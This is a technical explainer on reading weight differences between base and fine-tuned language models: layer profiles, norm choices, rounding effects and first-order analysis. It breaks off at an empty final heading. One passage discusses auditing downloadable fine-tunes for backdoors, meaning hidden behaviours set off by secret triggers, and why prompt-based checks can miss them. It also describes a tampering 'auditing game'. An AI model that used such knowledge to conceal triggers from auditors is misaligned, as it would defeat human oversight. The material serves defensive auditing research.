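# Comparing fine-tuned and base weights layer by layer: can the difference show where a behaviour was installed?

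## Weight differences and four meanings of "where"

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, and a much shorter second round, fine-tuning, adapts the base model to some purpose, such as answering questions or refusing dangerous requests. Both models consist of numbers called weights, arranged in matrices, and fine-tuning normally changes the numbers while leaving the arrangement alone. Anyone who holds both models can therefore subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix. The result is the weight difference:

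$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Researchers plot the size of this difference at each layer and often take the plot, called a layer profile, to show where training put a new behaviour. Whether it can show this depends a good deal on what "where" means.

### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smaller version of BERT, the 2018 Google model that the earliest studies used, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. In a model that generates text, a final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token.

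The running vector that each layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ the stream once that layer's attention block has added its part, then, leaving out normalisation steps,

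$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

If we apply this rule block by block, the final stream is the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added. Whatever layer 5 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a change to layer 5 can alter the input of layer 30.

Attention moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determine how strongly each token draws on the others, while its value and output matrices ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determine what is moved and how it enters the stream at the destination. The MLP block processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, a nonlinear function transforms the result, and a "down-projection" matrix returns it to the stream's width. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the role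 of attention as routing, and that of the MLPs as feature transformation and factual recall. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), a study of weight differences, analyses only the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection, because those two write directly into the stream.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers supplied by the developer, by making each token of those answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one to the other. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO,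 a common algorithm for this, limits how far the model's output probabilities can shift in one update.

All three methods use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that would improve the training objective. ΔW is the sum of those steps. The objective depends only on the model's output and doesn't specify which layer should carry the new behaviour.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the update, and developers combine it with any of the three. It freezes the base matrix and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product, up to a scaling constant, becomes the weight difference. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer also chooses which matrices receive such a pair, and ΔW is exactly zero everywhere else. Part of any LoRA profile therefore reflects this choice and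 would look the same whatever the model had learned.

### Two patterns and the usual inferences

Layer profiles often show either a slight change in every layer, with none standing out, or a change concentrated in the last few layers. People summarise the second pattern with a late-to-early ratio, which is the size of the change in the last layers divided by its size in the first layers. Both patterns can occur together, since a change can be small everywhere and still be largest at the end. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports both as established findings in its review of earlier work.

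Readers tend to treat the size of a weight change as a measure of its importance for one behaviour. They infer from a flat profile that the behaviour has no particular location, and that training strengthened something the base model could already do. If the profile rises in the last layers, they infer that the behaviour sits near the output, perhaps as a change of style that leaves the core of the model unchanged. Both inferences also conflate four questions, which need different tests and can have different answers.

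Take an invented case: a model of 32 layers that a developer has tuned to answer every question in rhyme.

| Question | Test | Answer for the rhyming model |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the weights move? | Subtract the base weights | A little everywhere, most in layers 29–32 |
| Where do activations begin to differ? | Run both models on the same text and compare them layer by layer | Layer 3 |
| Where does undoing the change remove the behaviour? | Reversion: restore the base weights in one block of layers | Layers 14–18 |
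| Where does the change alone reproduce the behaviour? | Transplant: put only some of the fine-tuned weights into the base model | Layers 14–18 together with either 19–21 or 22–24 |

Suppose the training answers were full of line breaks and old-fashioned words, and the layers nearest the output changed most because they learned to produce them. If those layers' base weights are restored, the model still rhymes, but in plainer words. Suppose the training answers were also short, and a small change in layer 3 marks every prompt as calling for a short reply. The activations (the vectors the network computes as it runs) therefore first differ from the base model's at layer 3. Undoing that change makes the poems longer.

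The rhyming itself begins in layers 14–18, which compute a rhyme sound early in the line and write it into the residual stream. Reverting those five layers to their base weights stops the rhymes, but transplanting them into the base model doesn't make it rhyme, because no later layer there uses the sound. In the fine-tuned model, layers 19–21 use it to raise the scores of rhyming words, and layers 22–24 independently do the same. Reverting either group leaves the rhymes intact, so a researcher who tested one block at a time would conclude that neither matters. But to make the base model rhyme, a transplant must include at least one of these groups along with layers 14–18.

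Nothing about this model is exotic. The first two questions come apart in any deep network, and a line of algebra shows how. Let $a$ be the input that reaches some matrix in the base model and $a'$ the input that reaches the same matrix in the fine-tuned one. The outputs differ by

$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}}\,a' - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W a' + W_{\text{base}}(a' - a).$$

The first term is the effect of this matrix's own change. The second comes from changes in earlier layers, and it can be large even where ΔW is zero. A large ΔW, in turn, has almost no effect on inputs that lie in directions it maps close to zero. A difference in activations also needn't matter for the behaviour. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that similarity measures can consistently show where two models diverge without identifying anything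 causally relevant.

The last two questions are about necessity and sufficiency, and their answers can differ because of redundancy. Barez and colleagues note that transformers usually have more parameters than they need and can process the same information in several places at once, so a component with a strong causal effect may still be a small part of the mechanism.

### Early measurements on BERT

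The claim that fine-tuned models stay near their base goes back to Radiya-Dixit and Wang's *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, with between 234 and 36,816 training steps per task, and measured how far the attention matrices moved. The L1 distance from the base, which adds up the absolute changes in the entries, was between 0.1 and 3.3, compared with 17 to 20 between two independent random initialisations. The angular distance was between 0.001 and 0.027, compared with 0.5 for unrelated matrices. Distance grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a weight difference at least partly reflects how long training ran.

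In the layer-by-layer results, deeper layers had moved more than shallow ones by L1 distance but less by angle. For the same models, then, whether the change rises or falls with depth depends on the measure.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang also trained BERT with some parts frozen at their base values. On a paraphrase recognition task, freezing the last two layers lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 89.4 to 88.8, which is within the spread between runs. When they trained only the small task-specific output layer on top of BERT, the model labelled every pair a paraphrase. So fine-tuning had to change something inside BERT, but not necessarily the last two layers.

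*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) is often cited for the view that fine-tuning mostly affects the top layers. Merchant and colleagues asked whether parameter updates are confined to a few layers or spread throughout the model, but they measured activations rather than the parameters themselves. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the similarity between every pair of token vectors in the base model, did the same in the fine-tuned model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that a layer arranges the tokens just as it did before fine-tuning.

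For MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. A model trained to find answers in a passage (the SQuAD task) resembled the base through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Grammatical parsing was the exception, with the model diverging as early as layers 4 and 5. Activations also changed much more on sentences like those in the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences, so the layer where they begin to differ depends on the prompts.

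Merchant and colleagues wrote that the similarity measure alone doesn't establish whether a change is important for behaviour, and they added a test in which they froze layers from the bottom up. MNLI accuracy held up until the freezing reached the last two layers.

Together, the two freezing experiments suggest that a task doesn't have to be learned in one particular place. BERT can learn MNLI with nearly all of its lower layers frozen, and it can apparently also learn such tasks with its last two layers frozen (Radiya-Dixit and Wang give detailed figures only for paraphrases, but report similar patterns on the other GLUE tasks, including MNLI). Freezing is also a different test from reversion, because training can work around a frozen layer, while reversion undoes changes that the trained model may already depend on. Neither early study reverted or transplanted any weights.

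### Why auditors compare weights

Interest in comparing models for safety has a separate origin. In 2018 the Clarity team at OpenAI, led by Chris Olah, came up with the idea of "model diffing", named after the "diff" that shows a programmer which lines of a file have changed. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), gave an early public account in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The same post describes the team's "auditing game", in which one researcher tampers with an image classifier, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher must then work out the tampering from the network's internals, without looking at its errors.

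Anthropic's interpretability team returned to the term in 2024 on its Transformer Circuits Thread. Programmers review software one change at a time, and the team hoped that safety reviewers might likewise focus on how a model differs from one already in use. This approach is attractive if fine-tuning makes few changes and leaves most of the model the same. In a first trial, the team broke down the middle-layer activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model into a million learned features. They found four to five thousand features found only in each model, most of which they could not easily interpret.

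Subtracting weights is a much cruder method than looking for changed features, but it requires only the two models' weights, not training data or prompts. Companies that release a model's weights often don't release its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, available for download by July 2025. Any of them might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt includes a secret trigger. An auditor who compares activations has to choose prompts, and may find nothing if none of them includes the trigger.

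Zhong and Raghunathan show the difficulty on a model with a known backdoor. A standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation in activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered ones. With only 10, it failed. The weight difference is the same whatever anyone types, and it includes the effect of the backdoor training whether or not the auditor has ever seen the trigger. (Their full method does go on to use live prompts, which it checks against directions taken from ΔW.)

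Comparing weights has less of an advantage over comparing activations for some models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Differences in activations on the first five tokens of random web text were enough to identify the subject, so an auditor of such a model still needs text but can use any text. However, mixing ordinary pre-training data into the fine-tuning set removed most of the trace, and an auditor can't assume that the developer didn't do this.

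Comparing weights without prompts answers only the first of the four questions. Reversion and transplant both require measuring a behaviour, and an auditor facing an unknown change doesn't have the prompts that bring it out. Regulators are also asking for more than the first answer. According to Ciaperoni and colleagues, the EU AI Act, several US state laws and Chinese rules on algorithms all now require providers of high-risk systems to document substantial modifications and the causal chain behind serious incidents.

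## Computing a layer profile and a late-to-early ratio

Subtracting a base model's eight billion weights from those of its fine-tuned version gives eight billion differences. A layer profile reduces these to a few dozen numbers, and a late-to-early ratio reduces the profile to one. Unlike the subtraction, these reductions take a lot of judgement, so two researchers who start from the same pair of models can report profiles that slope in opposite directions.

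### One number per matrix

The first step is to match the two models' tensors (stored arrays of weights) by name and shape. This needs care if one release packs the query, key and value matrices into a single tensor and the other keeps them separate, or if the developer added tokens to the vocabulary. In the second case, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, has rows with no counterpart in the base. Most releases store weights as 16-bit numbers. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, converts both models to 32 bits before subtracting, which keeps the subtraction from adding its own rounding errors.

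Next, each matrix's ΔW needs a size. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one at the input and one at the output, and gives each pair a strength, its singular value. For a ΔW with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the usual measures are these:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change (Frobenius norm) | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij}\Delta W_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$ | Total size of the change |
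| Relative change | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F \,/\, \lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F$ | Size compared with the original matrix |
| Root-mean-square change | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F \,/\, \sqrt{mn}$ | Typical change per weight |
| Energy share | $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2 \,/\, \sum_k \lVert\Delta W_k\rVert_F^2$ | This matrix's part of the whole model's change |
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | Greatest possible effect on an input of length 1 |
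| Effective rank | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, with $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ | Roughly how many directions carry the change |

Absolute change grows with the size of the matrix. If every weight moves by the same amount, a matrix with four times as many entries shows twice the absolute change. Root-mean-square change removes this effect, and *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) uses it to plot tensors of very different sizes side by side. The energies of separate matrices, unlike their norms, add up to the energy of the whole model, so we can calculate each matrix's share of the total.

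Effective rank has several definitions, which can disagree badly about the same matrix. The formula in the table is the participation ratio. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, use an entropy instead. They divide each singular value by the total of them all, compute the entropy $H$ of the resulting shares, and take $e^H$ as the effective rank. A third version, stable rank, is $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2/\sigma_1^2$ and depends only on the share of energy in the strongest direction. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, computed all of them for a small Qwen model after instruction tuning, as fractions of the highest possible rank, and compared them with pure noise:

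| Measure | Fine-tuning change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy version | 82% | 93% |
| Participation ratio | 38% | 75% |
| Stable rank | 10% | 44% |

The change looks nearly as diffuse as noise when measured by the entropy version of effective rank, but quite concentrated when measured by stable rank. Altaf attributes this to the change having a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, which the two measures weight differently. An effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without its formula and the corresponding value for noise.

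If the developer used LoRA, the published files may contain only the two thin matrices. The weight difference is then

$$\Delta W = s\,BA, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{r},$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a constant that the developer sets. With $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 64$, for example, $s$ is 2, and anyone who forgets it will halve every norm. The norms of $B$ and $A$ taken separately are of no use, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product unchanged. If a second stage of training continued from an existing adapter, the change made by that stage is $s(B_{\text{new}}A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{old}}A_{\text{old}})$, which can have rank up to $2r$.

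### From matrices to layers

In most current models a layer has seven large matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP block, including a "gate" matrix that controls how much of each expanded value reaches the down-projection. We can combine the sizes of their seven changes into one number in several ways. Suppose that in layer A one matrix changes by 0.07 and the other six don't change, while in layer B all seven change by 0.01. If we add the norms, both layers total 0.07. If we add the energies (the squared norms), layer A has seven times as much as layer B.

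Published studies differ in this choice and in what they measure. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) records the L2 norm of each layer's weight changes, which is the square root of their summed squares. *NormTune* (2026) sums the absolute changes of all entries. Wang computes the relative change of each tensor and averages the results, so a small tensor counts as much as a large one. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) divides the change of the whole layer by the norm of the whole layer.

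Other studies count weights or compare totals. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports the fraction of weights that changed by more than one millionth, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) divides the summed absolute change by the summed absolute weights of both models. *Memorization* (2025), a study of how a Llama model reproduces books, rebuilt 560 LoRA weight differences, measured the fraction of significant changes in each layer, and found them concentrated in the early layers. Memorising books may move early layers most, but a count of weights and a norm can rank layers differently, so this result doesn't directly contradict studies that find larger norms in the last layers.

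### The late-to-early ratio

No standard definition of the late-to-early ratio seems to exist. A reasonable general form takes a set $E$ of early layers, a set $L$ of late ones and a size $s_\ell$ for each layer:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} s_\ell}{\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\ell \in E} s_\ell}$$

A statement such as "the ratio is 3" leaves out which norm $s_\ell$ uses, which matrices it includes, where the early layers end and the late ones begin, and whether the ratio compares means or sums.

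All of these can matter. Take a model in which each early layer changes by 0.05 and each late layer by 0.10.

| Measure | Early layer | Late layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Energy | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Relative change, base norms 50 and 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Relative change, base norms 50 and 200 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

If the base norms are 50 and 200, two analysts can both be correct about the same model when one reports that the late layers changed four times as much as the early ones and the other reports that they changed half as much. Means and sums give the same late-to-early ratio if the two groups have the same number of layers. If the early group has eight layers and the late group has four, both sums are 0.40, so the ratio is 1 using sums but 2 using means.

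A late-to-early ratio also leaves out the middle layers, which can change the most. Wang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. Relative change was largest in layers 5 to 14, at around 0.06, and fell to 0.022 towards the end.

### A worked case with 40 layers

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) lists the size of the change at every layer of a model, so readers can compute the ratio in more than one way. The model is a version of Qwen3-14B that plays chess and does part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. Its last stage of training was 150 steps of reinforcement learning with LoRA, which raised its share of legal moves on 100 test positions from 48% to 61%. The weight difference covers only that stage, so the "base" is the checkpoint just before it. The size of the change at each layer is the sum of the Frobenius norms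 of the changes to its seven matrices.

The entries add up to 1.727 for the first 20 layers and 2.115 for the last 20, a late-to-early ratio of 1.22. Kshirsagar also gives figures for a second model, which reasons in words and was trained using reinforcement learning with the same reward.

| Layers compared | Reasoning in vectors | Reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 and first 20 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
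| Last 10 and first 10 | 1.29 | 1.22 |
| Last and first | 1.37 | 1.30 |

The late layers changed somewhat more than the early ones in each of these groupings, and the ratio rises as the groups shrink towards the two ends. The training in words changed the weights about twice as much in total, but its ratios are close to those of the other run, so the cause of the slope is probably not specific to reasoning in vectors. An energy ratio can't be calculated from these entries, because they are sums of norms and many different sets of matrix norms could give the same sum.

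Layer 19 stands out in the profile, with an entry of 0.120 compared with 0.093 and 0.095 for its neighbours. More than a third of the 0.120 comes from the layer's down-projection, whose change has a norm of 0.0437, the largest of any matrix in the model. One singular direction holds 89.2% of this change's energy. If many other directions split the rest, the participation ratio is close to $1/0.892^2 \approx 1.26$, and Kshirsagar reports an effective rank of 1.25. The average effective rank over all 280 matrices is 2.5, and the construction allows at most 32.

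Layer 19 has the largest entry of all 40 layers in the run in words and the second largest, after layer 38, in the other run. But the two changes there point in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). Both runs share an ancestor, a reward and a subject, so the large changes at layer 19 could come from chess or from something about Qwen3-14B that makes this layer easy to move. The profiles therefore don't establish that reinforcement learning put legal chess play there. Kshirsagar proposes copying the dominant direction into the earlier checkpoint to see whether it plays more legal moves, but leaves the experiment to future work.

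Kshirsagar also reports that the three MLP matrices hold 86.2% of the energy, and describes the change as concentrated there. But in Qwen3-14B these matrices contain about 81% of the weights in question, so an even spread would have given nearly the same figure. The gate matrices are better evidence of concentration, since they hold 56.5% of the energy with about 27% of the weights.

### What rounding removes

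Computers store weights with limited precision, so a trained change can be too small to store. In BF16, the most common 16-bit format for language models, neighbouring values are roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a weight must move by 0.2% to 0.4% of its own size before its stored value changes. A change big enough to alter a small weight can be lost to rounding in a large one, so a layer with larger weights will tend to show less of the same trained update.

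Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured the loss on Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They trained a small LoRA update to correct mistakes in programming tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed, and then merged it into the stored weights. If $Q$ stands for rounding to the storage format, the weights that users receive are $W' = Q(W + sBA)$. Two numbers describe the result:

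$$\rho = \frac{\lVert W' - W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert W' - W\rVert_F}{\lVert sBA\rVert_F}$$

The served change $\rho$ is the relative change that remains after rounding, computed over all the adapted matrices together. The retained fraction $\kappa$ is the norm of that remaining change divided by the norm of the trained change. In BF16, $\kappa$ was 34%, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same update into NVIDIA's compressed release of the model, which uses 8-bit and 4-bit formats, $\kappa$ fell to 7%.

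Rounding also alters the profile, because the formats differ from one part of the model to another. Nemotron-3.5 mixes attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text by another mechanism, and with layers that contain "shared experts", MLP blocks that process every token. The norms that Sandha and colleagues report for each part give these energy shares:

| Part of the model | Update as trained | Stored in BF16 | Stored in the compressed release |
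|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Mamba input matrices | 58% | 52% | 80% |
| Shared experts | 36% | 43% | 0% |

Training changed the shared experts, but none of their stored values changed in the 4-bit format, so subtracting the compressed weights would show no difference. In BF16, the surviving change points in a rather different direction from the trained one, with a cosine similarity of 0.26.

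Sandha and colleagues avoid the loss by rounding the weights at every training step, so that training optimises the part of the update that remains after rounding. They released two models made this way, with served changes of $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ in BF16 and $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ in the compressed format. Wang's average relative changes for eight instruction-tuned models are at least 170 times as large, ranging from 0.006 to 0.156.

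On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, the BF16 model gained 8.4 points over its base and the compressed model gained 1.2. Sandha and colleagues attribute the difference to where the format allows weights to change. The comparison has weaknesses. The 8.4-point gain falls to 5.8 when they use their own test of the base model instead of NVIDIA's score, and the compressed model gained more than the BF16 model on two of the other four programming tests. The two releases also adapt partly different matrices.

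Their control experiment is more convincing. They trained an ordinary LoRA update on the same data with the same settings, but without rounding during training, and merged it into BF16. The merged model matched the released one in served change ($3.1 \times 10^{-5}$), retained fraction (34%) and cosine similarity with its own trained update (0.26). It scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench, against 69.1 for the release and 63.3 for the base in the same set-up. Two models can therefore match on these measures and still behave differently, because the effect of the surviving changes depends on which weights moved and in which direction.

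Rounding during training can do more damage than rounding at the end. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), small steps are permanently lost if the only copy of the weights is in BF16. If the trainer keeps a 32-bit copy, they accumulate there until the BF16 value changes. Altaf's first experiments used BF16 throughout, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. He discarded those runs because the update he had measured was an artefact of the format.

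The same problem affects claims that reinforcement learning alters only a small part of a model. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. It counts a weight as unchanged if its two stored values differ by no more than a thousandth of the larger one, which in BF16 means the values are identical. A fixed threshold like *TopoTuner*'s can miss real changes to very small weights. Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) finds few unchanged weights in 32-bit numbers, more in 16-bit formats and the most in FP8.

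### Scale, embeddings and experts

Some changes to the weights have no effect on what the model computes. Before each block, a normalisation step scales the token's vector to a standard length and multiplies each channel $i$ by a learned gain $g_i$. The next matrix $W$ multiplies the result, so the output depends on $W$ and $g$ only through the product $W\,\text{diag}(g)$. Doubling every gain and halving every column of $W$ would therefore give $W$ a relative change of 0.5 without changing the model's behaviour.

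Wang tried a milder version on one layer each of three instruction-tuned models, multiplying the gains by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and dividing the corresponding matrix columns by the same factors. This increased the measured change in the attention weights by a factor of 7 to 23. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale a model so drastically, but the problem also affects comparisons between layers of one model, because pre-training may have left more of the scale in the gains in some layers and more in the matrices in others. Multiplying the gains into the matrices of both models before subtracting removes this particular ambiguity.

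*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports that the embeddings and output matrix changed more than any other part of the model when it learned Tibetan. Counting them as the first and last layers could therefore obscure changes in the layers between them. Some models also use a single matrix for both purposes, so it has no definite depth. Altaf leaves both out, which is sensible for a layer profile as long as the analyst reports them separately.

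Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLP blocks in a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Nemotron-3.5 has 512 experts per layer and uses 22 at a time. Summing the energy of the weight change over all the experts can make a layer look heavily changed when each expert moved only a little, while averaging can hide a large change in three or four of them. A plot by layer number is also awkward because 40 of the model's 88 layers are Mamba layers, 40 hold experts and 8 are attention layers. Sandha and colleagues trained none of the 512 routed experts, so the change in those experts is zero by design.

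### The wrong base and the missing baseline

A profile is meaningless if the supposed base isn't the ancestor of the fine-tuned model. Altaf found such a case in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The cosine similarity between the instruction-tuned version and the main published base was 0.00 in all 112 matrices. The true ancestor appears to be a checkpoint on a separate branch of the same release, with a similarity of 0.995.

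Effective rank would not have revealed the error, because the difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real fine-tuning change. Relative change is a clearer warning sign. For two matrices of equal norm and zero cosine similarity, $\lVert W' - W\rVert_F^2 = 2\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, so the relative change is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, far above Wang's values for instruction tuning. However, long further training can also change the weights considerably. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B descends from the Qwen2.5 base, and Wang measured a relative change of 0.83 and a cosine similarity of 0.64.

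Even with the right base, a ratio such as 1.22 needs something to compare it with. One option is to repeat the training with another random seed, which changes the order of the data and other chance elements. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, with 50 seeds, and the size of the change in each layer was almost constant across them. If that holds for language models, a single run gives a fair estimate of the profile its training setup produces. Kshirsagar trained each chess model only once, so how much their profiles vary between seeds is unknown.

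Agreement between seeds doesn't tie a profile to a behaviour, because runs with different training data may agree as well. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model, using different reinforcement learning methods and different data. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, where 1 means identical sets. Random positions would give 0.37 to 0.47, so some of the pattern comes from the starting model. To connect a ratio of 1.22 with reasoning in vectors, Kshirsagar would need several seeds, as well as runs on unrelated data with the same length and learning rate.

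## How a small change spread over many layers can alter behaviour

A layer profile shows how far the weights moved in each layer. The change in the model's output also depends on the inputs to those weights and on how later layers transform the result. For small changes, we can write the effect as a product of these factors, which shows how a change that looks negligible in every layer can still alter the model's behaviour.

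### The first-order account

A behaviour can be measured on one prompt by a single number $z$, such as the score of "Sure" minus the score of "Sorry" as the first word of the reply. If training changes a single matrix $W_\ell$ by $\Delta W_\ell$, and that matrix receives the vector $a_\ell$ in the base model, its output changes by $\Delta W_\ell a_\ell$. Later layers turn this into a change in $z$. When the change is small, their effect is approximately linear and is given by the downstream Jacobian $J_\ell$, a row of numbers that give the rate at which $z$ rises with each entry of the matrix's output.

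If training changed many matrices, each contributes a term of this kind:

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_\ell J_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell\,a_\ell$$

The index $\ell$ runs over all the changed matrices, and a full version also sums over the tokens of the prompt. The formula is approximate because a change in an early layer also alters the input of later matrices, from $a_\ell$ to $a_\ell + \delta_\ell$. This adds the term $J_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell\,\delta_\ell$, which the first-order formula omits because it is a product of two small changes. The formula becomes unreliable when the changes are large, or when one layer's change matters only in combination with another's, as in the invented rhyming model.

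A layer profile shows only one of the three factors, $\Delta W_\ell$. The input $a_\ell$ depends on the prompt, and the Jacobian depends on both the prompt and the behaviour. The Jacobian is close to zero if later layers don't use the matrix's output.

Singular value decomposition shows how the factors combine. If direction $i$ of $\Delta W$ has strength $\sigma_i$, input side $v_i$ and output side $u_i$, then

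$$J\,\Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(J u_i)(v_i \cdot a).$$

Each direction's contribution is its strength, times how much of it the input contains, times how sensitive $z$ is to its output. It follows that

$$|J\,\Delta W\,a| \;\le\; \lVert J\rVert\,\sigma_1\,\lVert a\rVert \;\le\; \lVert J\rVert\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert a\rVert.$$

The Frobenius norm of a weight change therefore gives an upper bound on its effect but no lower bound. The effect reaches the upper bound only if the change has rank one, the input lies along its input direction, and the resulting change in output points in the direction to which $z$ is most sensitive.

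Most changes of a given norm shift $z$ by far less than the maximum. The contribution $J\,\Delta W\,a$ is the inner product of $\Delta W$ with the matrix $J^\top a^\top$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, both have about 16.8 million entries, and two random vectors with that many entries have a typical cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{16.8\text{ million}}$, or 1/4,096. A random change therefore typically shifts $z$ by 1/4,096 of the maximum.

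On prompts that resemble the training data, a trained change can have far more effect than a random one of the same norm. This is because gradient descent builds $\Delta W$ out of gradients similar to $J^\top a^\top$, the gradient of $z$ with respect to the matrix.

### Shifts that agree and shifts that don't

Suppose each of 32 layers shifts the output by 0.03. If all the shifts point the same way, they add up to $32 \times 0.03 = 0.96$. If their directions are random, the squares of their sizes add instead, and the total is typically $\sqrt{32} \times 0.03 \approx 0.17$. The layer profile could be identical in both cases.

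Suppose the output $z$ is the difference between the scores of two words, and the base model gives the first word a probability of 40% and the second 60%. A shift of 0.96 towards the first word raises its probability to 64%, while a shift of 0.17 raises it to 44%. If the model always picks the more likely word, only the larger shift changes its choice, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

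There is reason to expect the changes in different layers to have the same direction of effect on whatever the training rewards. In one small step of plain gradient descent, each layer moves against its own gradient. To first order, each layer's change therefore lowers the training loss or leaves it unchanged, so none of these effects cancel. This argument covers only one step and one objective. Over a whole run the gradients change, and the layers may well have opposing effects on behaviour that the training data doesn't cover.

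Random changes can be harmful, though. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and added to each matrix a random change of the same norm as the real one from post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. A second version, which kept the real singular values but randomised the directions, scored 5.8%. The real change produces the official instruct model, which scores 64.5% (with a different prompt format, so the five-point gain is approximate). Any measure computed from singular values would give the second version's change the same profile as the real one, even though only the real one left the model able to solve most of the problems.

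This fits the first-order account if we consider more than one output. A random change barely moves any one score picked in advance, but the change in each layer moves all the scores a little, and solving a problem requires a long series of correct tokens. The ranking also depends on the behaviour we measure. On Wikipedia text, the real change raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 18.1 to 50.1, more than the random changes did.

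The norm of a weight change is also a poor predictor of side effects. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. It found that some small weight changes caused forgetting and some large ones did not. In experiments with small networks on images of handwritten digits, three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' output probabilities on the new task explained 96%.

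### One strong direction and many weak ones

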